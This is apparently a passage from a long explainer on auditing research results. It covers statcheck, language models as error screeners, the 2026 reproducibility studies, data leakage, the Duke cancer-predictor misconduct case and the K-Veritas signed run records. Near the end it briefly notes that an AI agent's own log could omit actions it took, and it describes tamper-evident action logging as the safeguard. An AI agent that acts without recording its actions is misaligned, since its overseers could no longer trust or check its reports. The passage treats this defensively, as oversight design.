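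Most of the false alarms arose because Schmidt's experiments measured the same people repeatedly, which can violate an assumption of the usual test. Researchers compensate with a correction that makes the p-value larger, but they customarily report the original degrees of freedom. The p-value then doesn't match the other reported numbers, even though the researchers did everything properly. If they had neglected the correction, the numbers would match and statcheck would pass the paper. Schmidt saw researchers on Twitter boasting that a clean report was a "health certificate", and thought that some of them should perhaps have been worried.

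The German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that Hartgerink had scanned papers without their authors' knowledge and published the results before the authors could check them. The society wanted authors to have a chance to respond first and false alarms to be removed at once. It argued that nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or public posts until its error rate was known.

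In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) replied that authors received an email when a report appeared and could comment on it. He was also rescanning the papers with a newer version of the software, because the old one had misread a type of test in 151 of 50,845 papers. One author whose paper had real errors called the report a "great service". In a separate response, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) gave the best argument for publishing the reports, which was that their private messages to authors about errors had led to no documented corrections.

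That is a good reason to make confirmed errors public, but Hartgerink published unconfirmed flags. Anyone who knew that Schmidt had corrected his p-values could have quickly dismissed most of the 30 false alarms. One person could not have checked the flags for 50,000 papers, but the society's proposal would have divided the work among the authors, who were best placed to do it.

### How accurate is statcheck?

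Statcheck's developers and critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) reports that the program classifies between 96.2% and 99.9% of results correctly, depending on its settings. These figures come from *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2017), which compared the program with a manual check. Schmidt reexamined that study's counts, which a comment below Nuijten's 2018 article lists in full.

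| What statcheck did | Result really inconsistent | Result really consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged it | 29 | 19 |
| Read it and passed it | 5 | 632 |
| Could not read it | about 22 (estimate) | about 413 (estimate) |

Statcheck correctly classified 661 (96.5%) of the 685 results it could read. But 651 were consistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 95% of the time. Of the 48 results statcheck flagged, 29 (60%) were actually inconsistent. It caught 85% of the inconsistent results it could read, but only about 52% of the estimated total, because it missed results that were in tables or not in APA format.

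These counts come from the settings with the lowest sensitivity (the share of real inconsistencies that the program catches), so other settings might have given better results. Schmidt's figures are still more useful than overall accuracy for deciding how to respond to a flag. A 60% chance of a real error is high enough to justify asking an author to check again, but far too low for a public accusation.

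The critics were also right about corrected p-values. In their original study, Nuijten's team had found the name of one common correction, Bonferroni, in only 0.3% of the articles and concluded that corrections hardly mattered. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his own computer. In the 2017 study, Nuijten's team accepted that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but found that corrections did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology as a whole. A program can therefore give a fair estimate for a whole field and still be badly wrong about one laboratory that uses an unusual design.

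Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, claims that the 2023 version of statcheck still contained bugs that users had reported, and calls the program's reliance on a single reporting style a design flaw. Böschen has developed a rival program for extracting statistics, so he isn't a neutral judge, but nobody disputes that statcheck misses many results.

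### What happened when journals adopted it

A journal can run statcheck before publication, when a false alarm takes an author a few minutes to resolve and causes no embarrassment. PsychOpen, a European publisher of psychology journals, runs it on accepted articles and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies.

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had introduced statcheck into peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistencies overall, and those that changed whether a result was significant, fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

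The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so other reforms at the same journals may have contributed. Nuijten and Wicherts therefore call their evidence preliminary. It is still better than the evidence most conferences have for their badges, because it compares similar journals before and after a specific change.

Authors may also have removed statcheck's flags without making their papers more accurate. The easiest way to remove a flag is to replace the p-value with the one statcheck calculates, even if the real mistake is in the test statistic. An author could also move the result into a table, where the program usually cannot read it, or add the word "directional" to the text. All of these changes would look like improvements in a study that counts only what statcheck can detect. There is no evidence that authors do this deliberately, and some probably just check their numbers more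 carefully. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* suggests that authors may take more care simply because they know statcheck will be run on their manuscript, but it doesn't measure this effect.

Designers of a machine auditor should expect both responses, because honest authors can use a published rule to learn what to fix, but anyone can use it to learn what the auditor cannot check. The auditor could limit the second use by reporting how many results it could read, which would distinguish a paper with nothing to check from a paper with no errors.

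### What consistent numbers can hide

In the hypothetical hospital study, the percentages would agree with one another because they all came from the same faulty count of patients. GRIM would not detect the error if the study had thousands of patients. Statcheck cannot detect whether researchers chose an unsuitable test, left out unfavourable experiments or invented the data. Someone who makes up a spreadsheet of data and analyses it with ordinary software will get consistent statistics.

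A reader who understands the methods section can sometimes notice an unsuitable statistical test. Language models can attempt this too, and they can read results in any format, including tables. They can't find the miscounted patients from the manuscript alone, but an agent that also reads and runs the code might.

### Language models as screeners

In early tests, researchers planted errors in papers and counted how many a model found. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in seven of 13 computer-science papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) built a much larger test with 713 paper-error pairs. They used language models to insert errors that would invalidate a central claim, and tested whether other models could identify and locate them.

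Language models have been much better at finding some kinds of error than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two openly available models on 145 verified errors. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, while Qwen2.5-VL found 28% from the text alone and 17% when also given the figures. Neither model noticed any case where the text reversed a trend. Pixtral-Large found 36% of numerical contradictions from the text alone, but only 20% when also given the figures. Both models are much weaker than the best now available, so these rates are probably out of date.

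Detection rates also mean little without false-alarm rates, since a model that objects to everything will find every planted error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors", and all three said that most did. GPT-OSS 120B said so about more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B about almost all of them. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that they reveal little about the articles.

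*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms more carefully. It gave AI reviewers 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, and a panel judged whether each flag was clearly false. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every system except two built on openly available models. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

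These rates are hard to compare with statcheck's 40%, although they look far better. statcheck's flags are all of one kind, and each is either right or wrong. The AI reviewers also raised general criticisms, which are rarely false and so lower the false-alarm rate. When GPT-5.5 received a more structured prompt for the machine-learning papers, its clearly false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. The panel also classed some flags as "ambiguous", and the false-alarm rate does not count these as errors.

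An error rate is easier to interpret for a narrow question. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for citations to works that do not exist. A person can usually settle such a flag with a search, just as an author can settle a statcheck flag by looking at the original output. General criticism takes longer to judge. With its original prompt, GPT-5.5 raised almost nine flags per machine-learning paper. Even with few clearly false flags, an editor who screened a thousand submissions would have nearly 9,000 to follow up.

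## If the code reruns, is the result correct?

A successful rerun shows that the published numbers follow from the code and the data. The script in the hypothetical hospital study would pass this test every time, even though it miscounts patients.

A successful reproduction does not mean that a finding is correct, according to *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers may have chosen an invalid analysis or made a coding error, or the study's design may not separate two possible causes. The result may also disappear under another reasonable analysis, or the researchers may have run many analyses and reported only the favourable ones.

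Their paper is one of four large studies of social science that *Nature* published together in April 2026. The four measured different things, and together they show how wide the gap can be between code that runs and a result that is correct.

### Coding errors in packages that run

The Institute for Replication, which organises teams of researchers to recheck published work, ran one of the four studies, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. Its teams examined 110 articles (79 in economics and 31 in political science) published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and nine also have someone rerun the code before publication.

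The teams computationally reproduced more than 85% of the results they examined. Broken file paths and missing packages did not count as failures, so a strict rerun of the untouched files would have given a lower figure. In another respect the 85% may be too low, because the teams used the ten-point scale of the Social Science Reproduction Platform and only scores of 5 and 10 counted as success. An article whose tables all reproduce from the cleaned data, but whose cleaning code fails, scores 9 and does not count.

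The teams also looked for mistakes in the code, and in 26 of the 110 studies (24%) they found errors that could have affected the article's claims. The main text rounds this to "approximately 25%", which is also the figure in a 2024 version of the study. The count includes minor errors as well as major ones, so 24% is not the share of studies with wrong conclusions. It leaves out missing packages, broken paths and software-version problems, and the study lists transcription and rounding errors separately.

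Ten studies had errors in the control variables, the other factors an analysis holds constant. Eight had errors in the selection of observations, five in the main explanatory variable, and four in the outcome. A few used a different statistical model from the one the article described.

One of the major errors was a very large number of duplicated observations. Suppose the data in the hypothetical minimum-wage study accidentally included every county twice. The estimated effect on teenage employment would stay the same, but the usual formula would count twice as many observations and shrink the margin of error by a factor of about 1.4. A test statistic of 1.5, which is too small to be significant, would become 2.1, which is large enough, and rerunning the code would give 2.1 again.

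Another major error was an incomplete difference-in-differences analysis. This method compares the change in employment in counties that raised the minimum wage with the change in counties that did not. The regression therefore needs a term for the employment gap that already existed between the two groups. Without that term, the estimated effect of the minimum wage includes the earlier gap.

Data editors do not look for such errors, and their reruns did not prevent them from being published. Only 18 of the 110 articles came from the three journals that do not rerun packages, so at least eight of the 26 articles with errors came from journals that do.

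The true error rate is probably higher than 24%. The teams may have missed some errors, and they could not check the data cleaning in packages that lacked the raw data or the cleaning code. The study gives two figures for the share of packages that had both, about 30% and about 45%, so more than half lacked at least one. False alarms seem to be a smaller concern. After exchanging replies through the Institute, no author still disputed that a reported coding error existed, although some disagreed with the teams about how much it mattered.

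Some teams rewrote the analysis, mostly in different software. Of 23 such attempts, ten gave identical numbers, ten showed minor differences and three showed major ones.

The supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* describes a team that ran a study's original code on the same data, but in a different version of R, a statistical programming language. R had changed its default method of generating random numbers in version 3.6.0, and this was enough to make about half of the study's main claims fail because their estimates lost statistical significance or changed sign. A checker who used the original version of R, perhaps in a container, would probably have reproduced every claim without learning that about half of them depended on particular random draws.

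### How many results survive another analysis?

The Institute's teams also tested the original analytical choices. They counted a statistically significant estimate as robust if it stayed significant, and in the same direction, when they analysed the same data in another reasonable way. Of 2,695 significant estimates, 72% were robust, though the rate depended on what the teams changed.

| What the teams changed | Significant estimates tested | Still significant in the same direction |
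|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Method of calculating uncertainty | 121 | 74% |
| Weights given to observations | 66 | 74% |
| Observations included | 966 | 64% |
| Outcome variable | 96 | 45% |

The rows overlap because teams sometimes changed several things at once. The 45% comes from only 96 estimates, all in economics. Some of these changes also made significance harder to reach. For instance, replacing a worker's income with a yes-or-no measure of whether it exceeds some level discards information, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

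An estimate can also lose significance while the effect stays about the same size. If a p-value moves from .04 to .06, the estimate counts as not robust, although very little has changed. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% as large as the published one. Only three articles had every significant result that the teams retested lose significance, but only 3.6% of articles had none lose it. Most of these articles therefore had some results that depended on the authors' choices and some that did not.

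The 72% also depends on the checkers' choices. Almost every team that wrote a plan departed from it after seeing what the package allowed. Six groups of analysts studied the project's records and mostly found lower robustness where the team had more coding experience, though fewer than half of their estimates were statistically significant. The study suggests that experienced researchers are better at spotting weak results, but they may also have chosen harsher tests, and the records do not show which explanation is right.

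An exact rerun repeats only one analysis of the data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another of the *Nature* studies, had at least five analysts independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. Nearly 500 analysts took part and frequently reached different conclusions from the same data, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge when hundreds of researchers reanalyze* (2026). The *Nature* study concludes that nobody should simply assume that the usual single analysis is robust.

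### Why nobody should multiply these rates

The robustness study is part of SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded to find out how far readers can trust published claims in social science. SCORE also produced separate studies of reproducibility and replicability.

To test reproducibility, Miske and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Data were available for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, they obtained the source data and could try to rebuild the dataset used in the paper. They tested 143 of these 182 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. An approximate match was one within 15% of the original effect or within .05 of the original p-value.

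Miske and colleagues reproduced results much more often when they had the code. Their accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, reports precise matches for 75% of papers with both data and code, 43% of papers with data alone and 11% of papers whose dataset they had to rebuild. Without the code, a mismatch may only mean that the checker cleaned the data differently, so a failed reproduction, like a successful one, does not show whether the finding is correct.

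*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. It found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 55% of the claims, or 49% if each paper counts equally. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined, and 13 measures gave rates between 29% and 75%.

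We can't multiply 24% by 74% and then by 55% to conclude that only one paper in ten is sound, because this calculation counts every paper without shared data as a failure. Miske and colleagues point out that such a paper might reproduce perfectly if somebody had the data. Its findings might also hold up in new data, which can be tested without the original data.

Multiplying would also make sense only if each project had started with the papers that passed the previous check, which the replication researchers did not do. They drew on a pool of 1,500 papers, tested only positive results, and could attempt only the studies for which they had the resources and a willing team. Psychology supplied 35% of the papers they finished but only 19% of those in the reproducibility study, where economics and political science were more common because economists and political scientists shared more data.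 The reproducibility study started with a random sample, but the researchers could test only the papers with usable data, so the papers they tested were no longer a random sample.

The Institute's figures do not fit into the chain either. Its 110 articles are newer and come from journals that require sharing, and its 72% is a share of estimates, while the 85% is a share of articles. When its teams added new data, 87% of the significant estimates held, compared with 55% of claims in the replicability study. But only 15 of the Institute's reports included such tests, and the new data often resembled the old (for example, a more recent wave of the same survey).

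To learn what share of papers pass every check, researchers would have to apply all the checks to one random sample of papers. They still would not know whether the results are reproducible in papers whose data they could not get.

### How random labels become predictable

In machine learning, data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model and inflates its score. In extreme cases, a model can score very well on data that contains nothing to learn.

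Researchers normally test a model on cases they did not use to train it. When they have few cases, they often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show how this can go wrong in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They simulate 50 cases, half in each of two classes, and give each case 5,000 predictors. The predictors are random numbers with no connection to the classes, so any model should be wrong about half the time. They then proceed as follows:

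1. Using all 50 cases, they pick the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class.
2. They cross-validate a simple model that uses only those 100 predictors. It gives each test case the class of the most similar training case.

Over 50 simulations, the average error rate in cross-validation was 3%. The true rate was 50%.

The cause is the order of the two steps. In a sample of 50, about 170 of 5,000 meaningless predictors will have a correlation with the class stronger than 0.3, in either direction, by chance. Because the test cases helped decide which predictors to keep, these chance patterns appear in them as well as in the training cases. The right procedure is to choose the predictors again in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training cases. Chance patterns in the training cases are then not expected to recur in the test cases, and the error rate returns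 to about 50%.

A checker who reran the faulty version would get the same low error rate. Changing the random seed would not reveal the fault, because the predictors are chosen before the 50 cases are divided. Even a robustness test with a different model could give a low error rate if it started from the same 100 predictors. The checker would have to notice that the predictors were chosen too early, or test the model on new cases.

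The hospital researchers could make the same mistake by using all their patients to choose among thousands of laboratory measurements before setting aside a test group. They could also leak data by putting a patient's first admission in the training data and the next in the test data. The model might then learn to identify the patient instead of learning what makes people return to hospital.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys reports of such mistakes. It lists 17 fields in which researchers had identified leakage, affecting 294 papers in total, and sorts the mistakes into eight types. Because the survey covers only cases that others had already reported, it shows that the problem is widespread but not what share of machine-learning papers have it.

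They then examined research on predicting civil wars. Some political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of war far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan selected 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that the complex models were better, and all four had leakage.

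One of the four papers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Country records have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on similar cases. If they do this before separating the test cases, the estimates can carry information between the training and test data. Two of the other papers reused the same filled-in dataset and so had the same leak. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

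### What a rerun makes possible

Re-execution is still useful, because the files a checker needs for a rerun also reveal most of these mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan could trace the leaks in the civil-war papers because the papers' authors had shared their code and data. An article may say that its authors filled in missing values and then tested the model, but readers may need the code to see whether the authors separated the test cases before filling in the values. The Institute's teams likewise found several studies that used weights in their main analysis without mentioning them in the article.

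A successful rerun also gives the checker a baseline. Suppose the checker reruns the hospital study and gets the published 84%. The checker then changes only the lines that miscount patients with no follow-up record, and accuracy falls to 79%. The five-point drop must come from the correction. If the original script had returned 81%, the checker could not tell how much of the difference came from the miscounted patients and how much from a missing file or a different software version.

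The comparison can cover only the steps for which files are available. In the Institute's project, 19% of teams said that missing raw data had limited their robustness checks, and 18% said that it had kept them from recoding important variables. Journals therefore have a practical reason to demand the raw data and cleaning code even when the tables already reproduce from a cleaned file.

Somebody still has to look for the errors. The Institute's teams worked on each article for an average of 13 days, reading the code, trying other analyses and writing a report. A student who reruns a package for a journal has a much narrower task. Shared files can also spread a mistake if people reuse them without examining them, as happened when two later civil-war papers built on a dataset that already contained the leak.

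## Would these checks catch results manipulated toward a desired outcome?

Most artifact checks rely on the author being honest and wanting the artifact to pass, though conferences and journals seldom say so. D'Elia and colleagues describe the EuroSys review as "collaborative rather than adversarial". Authors choose the claims that evaluators test, and they fix whatever breaks during the review. This works well for common faults, such as a forgotten file, because the author knows how to fix them and wants to. But it also helps a dishonest author, who learns from each exchange what the evaluators have noticed.

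*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, by Mamadou Keita and Christopher Homan, cites a meta-analysis of 18 surveys on research misconduct. About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. People probably under-report both. Even so, an auditor should expect to find questionable practices much more often than fabricated data.

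### Where manipulation enters

Whether a rerun can reveal manipulation depends on the stage at which it happened. The examples below use the hypothetical hospital study, whose model scores 84%.

| Stage | Example | Would a rerun show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data, before the package begins | Someone changes the recorded outcomes of patients the model got wrong | No |
| The choice of analysis | The team tries a dozen definitions of "returned to hospital" and reports one | No |
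| The choice of seed or subset | The team trains the model 20 times and reports the best run, or leaves out awkward patients | No, if the package contains the same seed or subset |
| The numbers, after the run | Someone types 84% where the program printed 81% | Usually |

Re-execution is best at catching edited numbers, because the program will print the original 81% again. The checker still has to compare that particular number, and will miss any edit smaller than the allowed tolerance.

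Without a rerun, an invented number is hard to spot. Keita and Homan print two tables of results for a text classifier and ask readers which one came from a real experiment, when neither did. Nothing in either table would give a reviewer much reason for suspicion, though they didn't test how often reviewers are fooled by such tables.

Reviewers can't detect dropped analyses from a package that contains only the reported one. A robustness check may show that the result depends on an unusual choice, but it can't show whether the researchers made that choice before seeing any results or because of the result it produced.

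### The best of twenty seeds

Suppose a team trains the same model with 20 random seeds and publishes only the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of 20 will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will overstate the model's typical performance by about 0.9 points. The expected overstatement is about 0.6 points with five seeds and about 1.25 with 100.

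The published run really happened, so if the team deposits its seed, a checker with the same software and hardware can reproduce the score exactly, and the paper earns its badge. If the team ran an equally good older method only once, the new method will still appear 0.9 points better on average. That gap is too small to explain the hospital model's six-point lead, but many machine-learning papers claim much smaller leads.

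A reported average can still be inflated if researchers choose which runs to include. The best five of 20 runs have an expected mean about 0.6 points too high, and they will look more consistent than the full set.

A checker can rerun the model with new seeds. If the authors published the best of 20 runs and the checker adds five more, all five will fall below the published score 80% of the time, because each of the 25 runs is equally likely to be the highest and the authors ran 20 of them. But if the authors ran the model only once, all five will still fall below their score one time in six. New seeds give a better estimate of the model's performance, but they can't prove that the authors picked their best run.

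Leaving out cases the model got wrong can inflate a score much more. A model that guesses at random will classify about 50 of 100 patients correctly. If the researchers drop 30 of the patients it got wrong, its score rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%. Anyone who reruns the deposited file will also get 71%.

### Rebuilding the Duke cancer predictors

The best-documented case of what checkers can and cannot find concerns the 2006 Duke study of patients' responses to cancer drugs. Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues picked the laboratory-grown cancer cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to a drug. They found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and built a model from those genes. In principle, a doctor could measure the same genes in a patient's tumour and use the model to choose a drug.

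Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to assess it. The two used the raw data and the published results to infer what the Duke team must have done. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) calls this work "forensic bioinformatics".

The Duke team had posted a table of numbers for the drug doxorubicin without naming the genes or cell lines. Baggerly and Coombes worked out how the team had transformed the numbers, applied the same steps to public data, and matched all 8,958 rows exactly. They could then identify the cell lines, and they found that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One line in the "sensitive" group was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

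The patient data for testing the model also had problems. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team replaced the file in 2008 with a list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were duplicates, and six of the duplicated samples had contradictory labels.

For cisplatin, the published list of 45 genes separated sensitive cell lines from resistant ones only after Baggerly and Coombes moved every entry by one row. They then searched for the cell lines the Duke team had used, changing one at a time and keeping the change that best matched the shifted list. With the right lines, Duke's software reproduced the published figure exactly, along with 41 of the 45 genes. The other four were the ones the Duke paper had highlighted as biologically interesting, and the study's gene chips did not measure two of them.

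A checker who reran this analysis would have missed the shift by comparing only the figure, but would have found it by also comparing the gene list. The reversed labels were harder to catch, because a rerun would have reproduced them. Baggerly and Coombes found another reversal in the test for the drug pemetrexed, which doctors were using to choose patients' treatment in a clinical trial. If the method worked, that test would have steered patients towards the wrong drug. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

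### Traces in the original files

Baggerly and Coombes also used information that nobody had meant to publish. In a study of breast-cancer patients on two drug combinations, the gene-chip scanner files recorded when each chip was run. The laboratory had run the chips for all patients on one combination in a separate batch and on a different scanner, so any difference between the two groups might have come from the equipment.

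Formulas in a spreadsheet showed that the Duke team had combined predictions for four drugs by adding the four probabilities and subtracting their product. This gave every patient a "probability" greater than 1, and the team then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The paper's methods section did not state this formula.

Such traces survive only in the original files. A plain text table would have contained neither the scanner dates nor the formulas, so a tidy replication package can be less informative to an investigator than an untidy one. The traces are also weak evidence of intent. Baggerly and Coombes presented the problems they found as simple errors that well-meaning researchers could make, and a reversed label looks the same whether it was accidental or deliberate.

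### Four years to a retraction

Baggerly and his colleagues first wrote to the Duke team in November 2006. The correspondence ended the following June, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). *Nature Medicine* published their criticisms in November 2007 with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who called their approach "reproducible and robust". Three journals, including *Nature Medicine*, later turned down further letters from Baggerly and Coombes. Meanwhile, Duke had begun three clinical trials that used the tests to choose treatments. By July 2010 the trials had enrolled 127 patients.

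Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes's paper appeared and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) raised questions, and asked two outside statisticians to review the work. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that all the validation samples in some newly posted data were mislabelled. Nevins asked Duke's leaders to keep the report from the reviewers, and they did so because they worried it might bias the review. The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", though they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

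The NCI then obtained data and code for the cisplatin test, could not reproduce the results, and asked Duke for the raw data. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found that the source measurements for one experiment differed from the values the NCI had received. The test's predictions were significantly associated with the values the NCI had received, but the association disappeared when the source measurements were used.

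Barry's comparison succeeded where the outside review had failed because he had the source data. The outside reviewers had relied on data from the people whose work they were reviewing, and so had the NCI. The NCI's failed rerun showed that something was wrong, but it could not show that somebody had changed the measurements.

A similar comparison exposed altered data in the doxorubicin work. The validation file listed 34 patients who had responded to treatment and 99 who had not, the same totals as in MD Anderson's original records. But 24 patients were mislabeled, 12 in each direction, so a consistency test such as GRIM would not have detected the errors. The test being validated appeared to work only when the false labels were used.

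The first retraction came in November 2010, four years after Baggerly's first letter, and Duke ended the trials at about the same time. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011. Duke also contacted 162 co-authors of 40 papers by Potti. None had called for a retraction before then, yet two-thirds of the papers needed to be partly or fully retracted.

The US health department's Office of Research Integrity did not issue its official finding until 2015. In HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), it found that Potti had altered data to make the predictors look more accurate, and listed the 24 reversed labels, 46 switched labels in a set of 89 lung-cancer samples, and the values he gave the NCI in 2010. Potti signed a settlement in which he neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played*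 (2015) describes the settlement as a five-year bar from research with Public Health Service funding, but the official notice requires five years of supervision if he takes up such research. The article also objects that the finding left out Duke's responsibility.

*Findings of the Office of Research Misconduct on the Duke U (Potti/Nevins)* (2015), a blog post, quotes a whistleblower alleging that a favourable subset was used as well: "Only those samples which fit the model best in cross validation were included". It also quotes Potti and Nevins saying that "we likely disagree with what constitutes validation".

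The Institute of Medicine recommended several safeguards for tests of this kind before anyone uses them to treat patients in a trial:

- Researchers should fix the whole computation, or "lock it down", and then confirm it on samples that played no part in building it. Where feasible, they should not know the patients' outcomes until they have applied the test.
- They should put the data in a database that somebody else manages, and make the code available.
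- They should discuss the test with the US drug regulator before validating it, and should not change it during a trial without amending the trial's protocol.

Blinding is the most useful of these safeguards against manipulation, because researchers who don't know which patients responded can't adjust the labels to suit the predictions. An independent database would have given outsiders something to compare the Duke files with, and neither safeguard requires an auditor to judge anyone's honesty.

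### Plans and logs

Pre-registration is meant to prevent researchers from dropping analyses or picking favourable seeds. They write down their plan before they see any results, such as training with seeds 1 to 20 and reporting the mean. In a registered report, they submit the plan for review, and the journal or conference promises to accept the paper whatever the results, as long as they follow the plan. D'Elia and colleagues say that a workshop on fuzzing, a way of testing software with unexpected inputs, has used this model successfully.

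The promise removes much of the reason to hunt for a good result, which a rerun cannot do. But somebody has to compare the finished paper with the plan, and computational experiments are often quick enough for an author to run them before registering the plan. Pre-registration also does nothing about altered data or edited numbers because, as Keita and Homan note, it commits researchers to a plan without ensuring that they follow it.

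A log of every run would expose the other 19 seeds. Many machine-learning researchers use logging tools such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, but they decide which runs to log, which to share, and whether to edit the records first. The logs are therefore useful evidence mainly when the researcher is honest.

### Signing the record of a run

Keita and Homan want conferences to require a record that the author cannot alter. They call the goal *experiment nonrepudiation*, which means that a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a particular run and the author cannot later change or deny it. The signed record is an attestation, and they set six requirements for any system that produces one:

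- **Passivity:** the system must not change the computation it observes.
- **Data blindness:** it must never read the dataset, so that authors with confidential data can use it.
- **Execution-binding:** it must link the numbers to the run that produced them, including signs of real work such as processor activity.
- **Tamper-evidence:** any later change to the record must be detectable.
- **Author-key separation:** an independent service, and not the author, must hold the key that signs the record.
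- **Independent verifiability:** anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author.

To use their own system, K-Veritas, an author puts a short command in front of the one that starts the experiment. K-Veritas then captures everything the program prints, computes hashes of the source files before and after the run, and samples processor and memory use every second. Hashes are short codes that change completely if even one character of the input changes. K-Veritas reduces the whole record to a single hash and sends only that to a server, which signs it.

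Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a formula. Let R be the true record of the run, and let R\* and σ\* be a record and signature that an attacker presents. Then

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The left side is the probability that a false record passes verification. The right side is the probability of forging a signature plus the probability of finding two records with the same hash, and both are practically zero. The formula applies only to attackers who can't interfere with the observer itself, and it covers only the integrity of the record, not the quality of the experiment.

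K-Veritas also tries to expose selective reporting by registering every run with the server when it ends, including failed and interrupted runs. In the example with 20 seeds, the record would show that 20 runs took place and the author kept one. Readers would still have to interpret that number, because honest researchers also discard many runs while fixing their code. An author could also do the first 19 runs without K-Veritas, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that it cannot detect such runs. They suggest combining it with pre-registration, which would only partly solve this problem.

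Keita and Homan admit other gaps too. An author who controls the computer's operating system or firmware can feed the observer false readings, and software alone cannot prevent this. A program can do heavy but meaningless computation and print whatever numbers its author wants. Anyone who stole the signing key could produce valid records for experiments that never happened. Keita and Homan argue that cheating would at least become harder, since an author who now needs only a text editor would have to run real computations or compromise a computer. This seems right for casual fabrication but is less convincing for selective reporting, where the author was running real computations anyway.

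Some short experiments also leave little to verify. One record in the K-Veritas registry covers a run of 1.8 seconds, which is too brief for the system to judge whether the hardware activity matches the claimed work. This limit is stated in the report. The registry held only 43 records in the October 2026 version of the paper, so there is little experience of how the system performs against authors who want to defeat it. Keita and Homan, who built K-Veritas, estimate that conferences could make attestations compulsory three to eight years after first adopting them.

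K-Veritas extends the idea to AI agents. Before a session begins, the operator specifies which kinds of action the record must include, such as writing a file or starting another agent. K-Veritas records each of these actions before it takes effect, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain. An agent's own log would not meet this standard, because a faulty agent could act and skip the entry.

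Because K-Veritas is data-blind, it would not catch the problem in the first row of the table above. If the Duke researchers had run their analysis under K-Veritas on the file with 24 reversed labels, the server would have signed the result, because the program did produce it from that file. K-Veritas can include a hash of the dataset in the record, which would prove which file the researchers used, but somebody would still have to compare that file with MD Anderson's original to discover that the labels were wrong.

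## What records make a computation auditable after the fact?

Suppose that two years after publication, an auditor wants to check the 84% in the hypothetical hospital study's main table. The auditor has to trace it back to the program run that printed that number or something close to it, and at each step needs a record made at the time.

### Backwards from one cell

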